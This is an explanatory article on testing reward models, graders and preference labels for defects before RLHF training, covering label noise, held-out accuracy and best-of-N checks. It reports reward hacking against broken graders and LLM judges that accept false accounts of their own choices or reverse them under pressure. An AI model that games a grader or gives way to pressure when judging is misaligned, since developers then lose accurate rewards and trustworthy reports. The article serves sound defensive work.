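# Checking reward models and preference data for defects before training

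## How does a reward signal shape a model, and where can it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model after it has learned to predict text. People compare the model's answers, their choices are turned into a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that score highly. Developers also use rewards from programs that check answers against a known solution, and from language models that grade answers against written criteria. In every version, the reward is the training algorithm's only information about what the developers wanted, so a systematic mistake in the reward can become a trait of the finished model. Training runs are expensive, and developers can find many of these mistakes beforehand by testing the reward directly.

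### From prompts to a reward model

Developers usually start with a model that already follows instructions. They collect prompts, sample two or more responses to each, and ask someone which response is better. This produces preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that "chosen" means only better than the alternative, and both responses may be wrong. Labellers often give a finer judgement, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but developers commonly reduce this to a binary choice before training.

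Some preference pairs can be labeled without human annotators. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. For instructions with a checkable constraint, Lambert describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish twice, once requiring every sentence to start with the letter g and once without that constraint. The constrained poem becomes the chosen response. The prompt stored with the pair has to include the constraint, because otherwise the label rewards starting sentences with g when the prompt didn't ask for it.

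Human labels are noisy even when labellers try to get them right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early application of the whole pipeline at OpenAI, in which labellers picked the best of four texts. Two labellers picked the same text 38 percent of the time when judging positive sentiment and 46 percent when judging summaries, compared with 25 percent by chance. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time.

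Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives a response a single score that predicts how much people would prefer it. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. Some teams download a public reward model instead. The language model in training, called the policy, then generates responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, the developers may add other terms such as a penalty for length, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption that the labels reflect some true reward that nobody can observe, and the hope that raising the reward model's score will raise the true reward too. The score that training optimises is called the proxy reward. To check whether the true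 reward has also risen, researchers judge the result by a more trusted measure, called the gold reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes a theory of how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

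If a reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5, A wins with probability σ(1), about 73 percent. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 2* of a course on the same material that only the difference between scores matters. A developer can therefore learn very little from a single raw score.

Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

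loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin.

| Reward margin | Probability that the chosen response wins | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69. Each pair pushes on the margin with a strength of one minus the probability in the middle column. Whether or not the labels are right, pairs that the model already orders as labeled soon have little effect, while a pair it confidently orders the other way keeps pushing at nearly full strength.

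### Training against the score

If the policy simply maximised the reward model's score, it would drift towards text unlike anything the labellers saw, where the score means nothing. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the starting model's outputs. (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Write π for the policy and ρ for the starting model. The reward for response y to prompt x becomes

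R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

and training maximises its average over prompts and sampled responses. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that price, a response that scores 2.0 and has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start pays 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, and keeps 1.7.

The same paper gives the optimal policy for this objective, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90 percent of the time and a gushing answer 10 percent, and the gushing answer scores one point higher. The gushing answer's probability rises to 23 percent with β = 1, 45 percent with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9 percent with β = 0.1. If the extra point came from a defect, the penalty would limit its effect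 at β = 1 but barely limit it at β = 0.1.

The KL penalty keeps text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models on sentiment without it, the models produced strings of exclamation marks and repeated cheerful adverbs. But recent training often omits the penalty. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained with no effective KL penalty, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs without one.

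Small errors in the reward can also matter more than their size suggests, because many training runs rescale rewards. Many runs, including those of Plesner and colleagues, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last is rescaled to +1.5 and the others to −0.5, exactly as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. When the rest of the reward is tied, an accidental bonus of 0.02 therefore affects training as much as a bonus of 1 would.

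Best-of-N sampling shows what a reward model favours and takes much less compute than training. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the model that generates them. (Fine-tuning that model on the winners would be a different method, rejection sampling.) In one of Lambert's worked examples, the four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the procedure returns the first. Like training, best-of-N moves output towards whatever scores highest, and it makes rare behaviour easier to find. If one response in a hundred contains a trick that the reward model overrates above everything else, a single draw contains it 1 percent of the time and the best of 100 contains it 63 percent of the time. However, best-of-N can only select from what the starting model already produces, whereas training can reach stranger outputs through many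 small steps.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but no separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the favoured policy. If that policy is proportional to ρ · e^(r/β), then r equals β · log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when the rejected response's score is subtracted from the chosen one's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the implied margin is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14. The implied probability of a win is then only 53 percent, so training continues to increase the margin. Because DPO provides no finished reward model to examine before training, checks for defects have to be made on the pairs.

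### Graders, rubrics and combined rewards

A grader is any program or language model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning, whether or not it learned from preferences. Some graders compare a final number with a known answer or run code against tests. Others are language models prompted to give a verdict. Lambert reports that these judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models but are cheaper to set up, and that developers use them widely.

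For open-ended tasks, the grader often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes rubrics written for a particular prompt from a constitution, a set of principles that applies to all prompts. A mistake in a constitution can therefore distort the reward for every prompt, rather than for just one. The survey also notes that rubric verdicts can be used as a numerical reward or as labels on pairs for DPO.

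In the scheme that Plesner and colleagues used for medical questions, each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the grader answers yes or no for each. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked yes, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives +5 for naming the warning signs, +3 for advising a visit to a doctor and −4 for recommending a drug dose without asking the patient's age. A response that does the first two and avoids the last earns 8/8, or 1. A response that names the warning signs but recommends a dose without asking the patient's age, and doesn't advise a visit, earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

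Most rewards then combine several such scores, using constants that can each be set incorrectly. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, weights the rubric score at 0.5, formatting at 0.2, citations at 0.2 and use of search at 0.1. The rubric runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtract up to 0.5 from long responses, with a penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and rises linearly until the limit of 8,192.

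### Six classes of defect

A defect is a difference between the reward and what its makers intended. Defects fall into six classes, each shown here with an invented example.

- Reversed signs or labels: the −4 in the medical rubric loses its minus sign, and the response with the reckless dose now scores 9/12, or 0.75, ahead of the careful response at 0.67.
- Wrong labels on some pairs: a tired labeller clicks the left-hand response for the last forty pairs of a shift.
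- Wrong input to the scorer: a script cuts every response at 512 tokens, so the reward model scores long answers without their conclusions.
- Reward for an unintended feature: the answers that labellers liked happened to contain more bullet points, and the reward model now scores bullet points highly in a letter of condolence.
- Wrong weighting of combined rewards: someone swaps two values in a configuration file, correctness counts for 0.3 and courtesy for 0.7, and a polite wrong answer beats a blunt right one.
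- Unintended values: the reward model scores answers that defer to authority above equally good answers that question it, though nobody asked for deference.

The classes differ mainly in what needs repair. A reversal is one mistake with a consistent effect, and one edit fixes it. Scattered wrong labels leave most of the ordering intact and need relabelling. When the scorer receives the wrong text, the reward model itself may be fine. The last two kinds of learned preference overlap, but a feature is a property of the text, such as length, and a value is a stance on what matters in the world. Lambert lists features that models are known to learn from preference data, including verbosity, formatting habits and the opening words of a response.

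Weighting errors deserve their own class because every component can be correct while the total is wrong. A report that scores 0.9 on the *DEEPRUBRIC* rubric, 0.5 on formatting, 0.4 on citations and 0 for search totals 0.63. A thinner report with 0.4 on the rubric and full marks elsewhere totals 0.70. The designers may or may not want that ranking, and inspecting the four scorers one at a time would not settle it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of bug from reward hacking (high reward for behaviour that defeats the purpose). In one of its test environments, an agent collects treasure on a grid, and the only fault in the reward is that one constant is too low. The researchers cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so it makes local sense for the agent to stay with the small treasures.

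A reward can also go wrong because its makers wanted the wrong thing. If a company sets out to build a flattering assistant and gets one, the goal was poor but the reward works as intended. The reward is defective if the company forbids flattery in its labelling instructions but gets a flattering assistant because its labellers liked being flattered. Checkers can distinguish the two cases by showing the makers what the reward favours and asking whether they intended it.

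Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written references, by 96 percent to 4 percent on the Reddit posts, so training succeeded by the labellers' standard. But the researchers saw a mismatch between the quality they had wanted the model to learn and what the labellers had evaluated, possibly because looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. That mismatch makes the copying a defect, even though the written instructions didn't rule it out.

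### Why these defects are quiet

Reward defects usually don't cause a crash or a collapsing score that would alert someone, because the usual measures of a healthy run come from the same faulty signal. The reported reward rises when optimisation works, whatever the reward stands for. In an extreme case, someone might swap the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. The Bradley–Terry loss relies on the labels to determine which response should score higher, so the reward model learns reversed scores and its loss falls just as smoothly. The policy is then trained to maximise the reversed scores, and its reward curve also looks normal. OpenAI's 2019 project had a similar reversal, in the code rather than the labels, and its researchers noticed only after training had finished.

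In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured the gap between reward and correctness using deliberately broken graders. One arithmetic grader accepted a response if the right number appeared in the wrong place, such as before a different final answer. Ray ran a simple search that kept and mutated the response templates that earned the most reward. With the broken grader, the search finished with an average reward of 0.967, but only 0.154 of the responses were correct according to a strict grader. When the search used the strict grader, reward and correctness were both 0.762. Someone comparing the two reward curves would have preferred the broken grader. The set-up is artificial because the template pool contained exploitable responses from the beginning, whereas a language model would first have to find them. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how quickly such responses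 take over, but the reward curve would be misleading even if they took over more slowly.

Faults elsewhere in the training code can be just as hard to notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. The code averaged a quantity over the whole response when it should have kept a separate value for each token. The loss fell and the evaluation metrics seemed to improve, but the updates were wrong throughout every affected run. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published DeepSeek-V3 specification of the method. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known measurement would have revealed had anyone used it, and puts the TRL error in the first group because nothing measured during training would have shown it. That seems right for monitoring during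 the run, but a test beforehand with two tokens and a hand-calculated answer would have exposed the error.

### What makes a check a sanity check

A test like that is a sanity check. It uses few resources, it happens before the full training run, and its expected result is known in advance.

Testing a grader can take far less compute than training a model with it. Plesner and colleagues used more than 11,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to find out how a range of graders affected the models trained on them. Ray tested broken graders locally in plain Python, without a graphics processor. Only training shows what a policy will do with a grader's errors, but a grader that gives full marks to a wrong answer needs fixing before training starts.

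A check needs a result known in advance, which is the property people most easily skip. A mathematics grader, for example, should give full marks to the reference solution and none to an empty response. If it fails to do either, it is plainly wrong, and nobody has to interpret the result. Now suppose a new reward model has a held-out accuracy of 74 percent, meaning that it scores the chosen response higher on 74 percent of the preference pairs kept out of its training. If nobody wrote down beforehand what accuracy a sound reward model should reach on those pairs, this figure is only a measurement, and people would have found an explanation for almost any value. It would become a check if an expected range had been set in advance, based on how often labellers agree with each other.

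Some defects fit this description far better than others. A reversed sign violates an expectation that is easy to write down. Expectations about unintended values are harder to write down, because a developer would first have to think of the value and decide what a neutral score on it looks like.

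## How many wrong labels does it take before a check notices?

Every large preference dataset contains some wrong labels, so finding one tells a developer very little. Developers need to know how many there are, and whether the usual measurements would change if there were more. They can look for wrong labels by inspecting the pairs or by measuring the accuracy of a reward model trained on them.

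### Checks on the data alone

The first step is to find out which column means "chosen". A dataset may store a label of 0 or 1 with no note of which response it refers to, and a wrong guess reverses every pair. Reading a few pairs settles this, even though readers often disagree with labellers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports about 63 percent agreement between researchers and the labellers of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between two assistant responses. At that rate, someone who reads 50 pairs with the labels hidden and picks the better response in each should match about 32 labels if the columns are right and about 18 if they are swapped. The chance of matching fewer than half when the columns are right is about 2 percent.

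A script can then look for empty responses, identical responses, and pairs that appear twice with opposite labels. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports 54 pairs with an empty response and 548 with two identical responses among about 76,000 HH-RLHF training pairs. A reward model can't learn anything from two identical responses, because it gives both the same score whichever one is labeled better. Such pairs do little harm when they make up less than 1 percent of the data, but a jump in their number between two versions of a dataset suggests that a processing step has broken.

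Finding wrong labels takes judgement. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their lab relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs. The annotators could pick one response, call both good or call both bad. By majority vote, they preferred the response the dataset marked as rejected in 25 percent of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25 percent. With 160 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

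Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2 percent of the pairs on which their annotators disagreed to plain mislabelling. In 37 percent, the annotators applied the same standard with different strictness. In 29 percent, they wanted different things from a response, and in 28 percent, the question had no objective answer (for example, what to see in San Diego). The pairs with two bad responses have another cause, which is that the original labellers had no way to reject both. In one such pair, both responses help the user plan a burglary.

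Estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF depend heavily on the method of checking. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, had people check 100 random pairs, and they found 13 wrong labels and 18 ties. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between the responses in each training pair four times, and in 27 percent of pairs it chose the rejected response at least three times. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, and it flagged 39 percent. That figure is probably too high, because Pan and colleagues seem to have labelled each response separately (their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs), and a good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled.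 Their Cleanlab figures for five public datasets range from 1.4 to 48 percent.

A developer can't take an expected error rate from this literature. The practical way to estimate one is to hide the labels on a random sample and have people relabel it under the project's own instructions, with "both bad" allowed as an answer. Reading the data can also reveal faults that nobody wrote a script to detect, such as the scoring error in the UltraFeedback dataset, which people found only by manual inspection.

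### Cleaning labels automatically

Relabelling everything by hand is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 such methods from three families.

- Language-model judges: GPT-4o scores both responses, and the label is suspect if the rejected one scores higher.
- Reward models: one method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and suspects the pairs with the lowest average margins. Another lets six public reward models vote.
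- Heuristics: these mostly judge the material and ignore the label. One keeps the prompts that cover the most topics, and another measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

Most of the methods come in two versions, one that removes the suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, then had a separate reward model score the responses. These are some of the average scores:

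| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average on all four datasets, and removal beat flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. But across all 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the average score above the uncleaned baseline in only 22 of 52 cases. Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate", which was above 50 percent in 45 of the 52 cases, but it counts every tie in favour of the cleaned data, so 50 percent isn't the break-even point.

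Yeh and Li attribute the advantage of removal to the kind of pairs the vote flags. They read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had unusable prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping the label can't repair such a pair, but it can help where many labels are backwards. *RLTHF* (2025) describes flipping the labels that a reward model contradicted, which made up 25 percent of HH-RLHF and 20 percent of a summarisation dataset. DPO gave better results on both datasets after the flips. In the table, flipping by majority vote also beat no cleaning on HH-RLHF.

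None of this measures how many wrong labels a method finds, as Yeh and Li acknowledge, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Min and colleagues therefore flipped some labels themselves. In one set of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs they flipped 6.6 percent to favour longer responses, and in another 4.2 percent to favour flattering ones. Their detector uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a small trusted set would change if a training pair counted slightly more. It treats pairs that would raise the loss as suspicious. It ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery, against about 60 percent for the other scoring methods. On the original labels, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be wrong, compared with the 13 in the random sample. However, the trusted set has to target a particular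 bias. To find labels that favoured length, Min and colleagues needed a set in which the better response was also concise.

Random flips are harder to find. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped 10 to 30 percent of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then flagged the labels that the model contradicted during training. This method flagged 30 to 31 percent of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13 percent of the clean ones. Between 24 and 50 percent of the flags were correct, depending on the flip rate.

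Better software can only go so far, because Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on any method that has one label per pair. Suppose the true reward margin of a pair is d, and the label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Even a detector that knows d exactly will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeller chooses the worse response 5 percent of the time when the reward margin is 3, 27 percent when it is 1 and 45 percent when it is 0.2. An unexpected label on a close pair is therefore hardly evidence of a mistake, and only more labels for the same pair would help identify one.

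Cleaning can also miss the error when every label is reversed, because reward models trained on that dataset learn the reversed preferences. A committee of reward models trained on other data would rank most pairs opposite to their labels, so it's worth recording the share of such pairs before removing any.

### The arithmetic of held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy, the share of reserved pairs in which the chosen response scores strictly higher, is the usual check on a trained reward model. It depends on the test labels as well as on the model. Let A be the share of pairs in which the model prefers the truly better response, and e the share of test labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent,

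observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

The first term covers pairs where the model and the label are both right. The second covers pairs where both are wrong and so agree by accident. With A = 80 percent and e = 10 percent, the observed accuracy is 72 + 2 = 74 percent.

Wrong test labels pull every result towards 50 percent. If a quarter of them are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75 percent, one with a true accuracy of 80 percent scores 65, and one with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores 60, so the ten-point gap between the last two shrinks to five. A team that sees 65 percent can't tell from that number alone whether it has a mediocre model or a good model tested on bad labels.

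The independence assumption often fails, and observed accuracy then overstates true accuracy instead of understating it. If labellers favoured long responses in the training pairs, they probably favoured them in the test pairs too, and a reward model that has learned this bias is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes.

A complete reversal is the extreme case. If only the sign of a reward model's output is reversed, every pair it ordered correctly becomes wrong, so a model with 72 percent accuracy falls to 28 percent (assuming no ties), which is easy to notice. But if a script swaps the chosen and rejected columns before the data is split into training and test sets, the model learns the reversed order and every test label is wrong too. The model's true accuracy is 28 percent, but the formula gives a measured accuracy of 0.28 × 0 + 0.72 × 1, or 72 percent. Held-out accuracy catches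 a reversal only if the test labels come from a source that the reversal didn't affect.

An accuracy far below 50 percent is as informative as one far above it, but averaging can hide it. Liu and colleagues tested several public reward models on a cleaned version of the HH-RLHF test sets. One of them, Beaver-7B, scored 46 percent on the mixed set, which looks like coin-tossing. There were also four separate sets, one for harmlessness and three for helpfulness. It scored between 62 and 66 percent on three of them but only 25 percent on the basic helpfulness set. It was ordering the pairs in that set backwards with some consistency, and a developer who looked only at the mixed figure would have missed that. (Whether a reward model with high accuracy also trains a good policy is a separate question.)

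### Would anyone notice a swapped choice?

Wu tested whether the people or models producing the labels would notice if a system recorded the opposite of what they chose. The experiment was on choice blindness, a known effect in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has replaced their choice and then defend the replacement.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to give a reason. On four trials per person, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of these 200 swapped trials, so 91 percent of the swaps went unnoticed (95 percent confidence interval 86 to 94). Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked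 an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then was shown the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91 percent is the share of swaps that participants didn't mention, and some of those participants may have remembered their choice. In 69 trials, the reason they gave matched the response they had originally picked. In 42 it matched the swapped one, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Wu argues that whether participants noticed the swap doesn't matter to the dataset, because annotation platforms record labels but not private doubts.

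The experiment shows that a lack of complaints from annotators is weak evidence that a tool records their choices correctly. A developer can test the tool directly by clicking left, left, right and checking that it stored the same sequence. The experiment doesn't show that 91 percent of ordinary labels are unreliable, because its second page showed only one response, whereas professional tools often keep both in view, and because ordinary labelling rarely asks for reasons.

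Wu then ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and Wu then told it matter-of-factly that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent, more often when their original preference had been weak. Some models resisted because they could reread their own reasoning. When Wu had the models first choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, and three other models also accepted the false statement significantly more often, while six stayed near zero.

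Pressure changed the models' choices much more often than misinformation did. When the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in in 91 percent of trials. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error invalidated the results for two others. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, asking a judge in the same conversation whether it is sure is a poor way to verify its labels. Running the judge again in a new conversation, with the two responses in the opposite order, avoids both problems.

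### Reward models trained on swapped labels

If neither people nor judges catch the swaps, the reward model's accuracy might still reveal them. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on the 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs after randomly swapping 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels, repeating each DeBERTa run with five random seeds and each Gemma run with three.

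Accuracy barely moved at first. DeBERTa lost 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. Its accuracy fell to chance, a loss of 17.4 points, only at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information. The average reward margin shrank much sooner. Wu fitted a curve to the margin and estimated that it halves when 16.3 percent of labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma.

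The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B with probability p, and someone swaps a share s of the labels. A now appears as the chosen response with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. If s is below one half, this probability stays on the same side of 50 percent as p, so a model with unlimited data would still order the pair correctly. But the margin the model should learn is the logarithm of the odds, and swapping labels shrinks it towards zero.

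| Labels swapped | Ideal margin, clear pair (p = 0.9) | Ideal margin, close pair (p = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so it drops only once margins are small enough for training noise to push them across zero. By this calculation, the margin should halve at 25 percent or earlier. Gemma's figure is 32.6 percent, so a real model trained for one pass over the data evidently doesn't reach the ideal fit.

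Other experiments have found the same slow decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B reward model scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, when its training labels had no added noise, and its accuracy fell gradually with random label noise. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley–Terry reward model's accuracy fell to chance once half the labels were flipped.

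A reward model's preferences can change more than its accuracy does. With 10 percent of labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered 11 percent of the test pairs differently from the clean model, but accuracy fell only slightly because most of the changes cancelled out, with some pairs becoming right as others became wrong. The scores also came to depend more on length. The correlation between reward and length was 0.16 in the clean model, and the rank correlation was 0.39 in the model trained with half its labels swapped. A policy could therefore learn to favor longer responses even from a reward model whose training labels carried no information.

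Wrong labels can do more damage when they follow a pattern than when they are random. Wu also swapped 30 percent of the labels by margin, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both architectures, and DeBERTa then ordered 40 percent of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44 percent). Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs, although the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. Close pairs are also where Wu's judges were most easily swayed and where, by Luo and colleagues' limit, no detector can do well from a single label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports further damage from patterned errors. Labels were flipped according to features of the pair,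 and the accuracy of ordinary DPO fell sharply as the flipped share rose towards 40 percent.

Wu used best-of-N sampling to test whether corrupted reward models would select worse responses. A separate model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model scored the first N, and the clean reward model then scored the top-rated response to give the gold reward. With clean labels, selection raised the gold reward by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption rose, and at 50 percent selection was effectively no better than picking at random. Yet the scores every corrupted model gave its own selections kept rising as N grew.

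This result needs two qualifications. The judge was the clean reward model, which favours the clean selector. The most striking failure also came at 50 percent corruption, where held-out accuracy had already fallen to chance, so anyone who checked it would have noticed the problem. Corruption of around 10 to 20 percent is more dangerous because it is harder to notice, though it does less harm. When Luo and colleagues trained a small language model with ordinary DPO, the model trained with 10 percent of labels flipped won 45.9 percent of comparisons against the one trained on clean labels. With 30 percent flipped, it won 34.5 percent.

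### Telling a small drop from chance

Could a careful team notice a drop of 0.9 points? Suppose it measures one reward model at 70 percent and another at 69.1 percent, on separate sets of test pairs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of pairs it needs for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

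which comes to 7.84 × 0.4235 / 0.000081, or roughly 40,000. Wu's test set had 8,552, large by the standards of the field. At that size the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, so a real drop of 0.9 would usually pass for noise.

Scoring the same pairs with both models helps a lot. McNemar's test excludes the pairs that both models get right or both get wrong, and checks whether the remaining pairs favour one model more than expected by chance. With the 11 percent disagreement that Wu measured, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 11,000 pairs. The last column of the table shows how often McNemar's test detected the corruption when Wu compared single DeBERTa models.

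| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (points) | Pairs per model, unpaired, from 70% | McNemar's test detects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | about 40,000 | 64% of comparisons |
| 20% | 2.5 | about 5,400 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | about 1,700 | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | about 120 | 100% |

Wu also used a permutation test on groups of five models, which detected every level of corruption, including 10 percent, with p below 0.01. The corruption is therefore detectable from the models' outputs, but a suitable comparison is hard to get. Both tests need a reward model trained on labels known to be clean, and the group test needs several models of each kind. A team that had clean labels for the whole dataset would train on those instead of testing the suspect ones. The nearest practical substitute is a reward model trained on an earlier batch that the team has reason to trust, scored on the same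 test pairs as the new model.

The alternative is to go back to relabelling, where the quality of the relabellers matters more than the number of pairs. If relabellers match correct labels only 63 percent of the time, swapping 10 percent of a batch's labels lowers the match rate to 60.4 percent, and the team would need about 5,500 pairs from that batch and as many from a trusted one to detect the difference. If they match correct labels 90 percent of the time, the rate falls to 82 percent, and about 290 pairs from each batch are enough. A team can reach 90 percent by using several relabellers and keeping only clear-cut pairs. Checking only those pairs can detect a software fault that swaps labels at random, because the fault affects clear pairs as often as close ones. It would miss labellers who make mistakes only on close pairs, and those mistakes did the most damage in Wu's experiment.

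## Does high held-out accuracy mean the trained model will behave well?

Very low held-out accuracy is a reliable sign that training will go badly, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence that it will go well. Accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses, while training moves the policy towards whichever new responses score highest. Accuracy also counts every pair equally, although the highest scores matter most in training, and it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

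### How closely accuracy tracks the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which made 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on pairs from RewardBench. They also optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, and compared the improvements:

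share of improvement kept = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start).

G_start is the starting model's average gold reward, and the other two terms are the averages after optimising against the proxy and against the gold model. A result of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative result means optimising against the proxy made the policy worse.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share of improvement kept was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which understates those figures, but they also found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. The ten models differed only in their share of flipped labels,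 so the experiment covers a single kind of defect.

The correlation also depended on who wrote the test responses:

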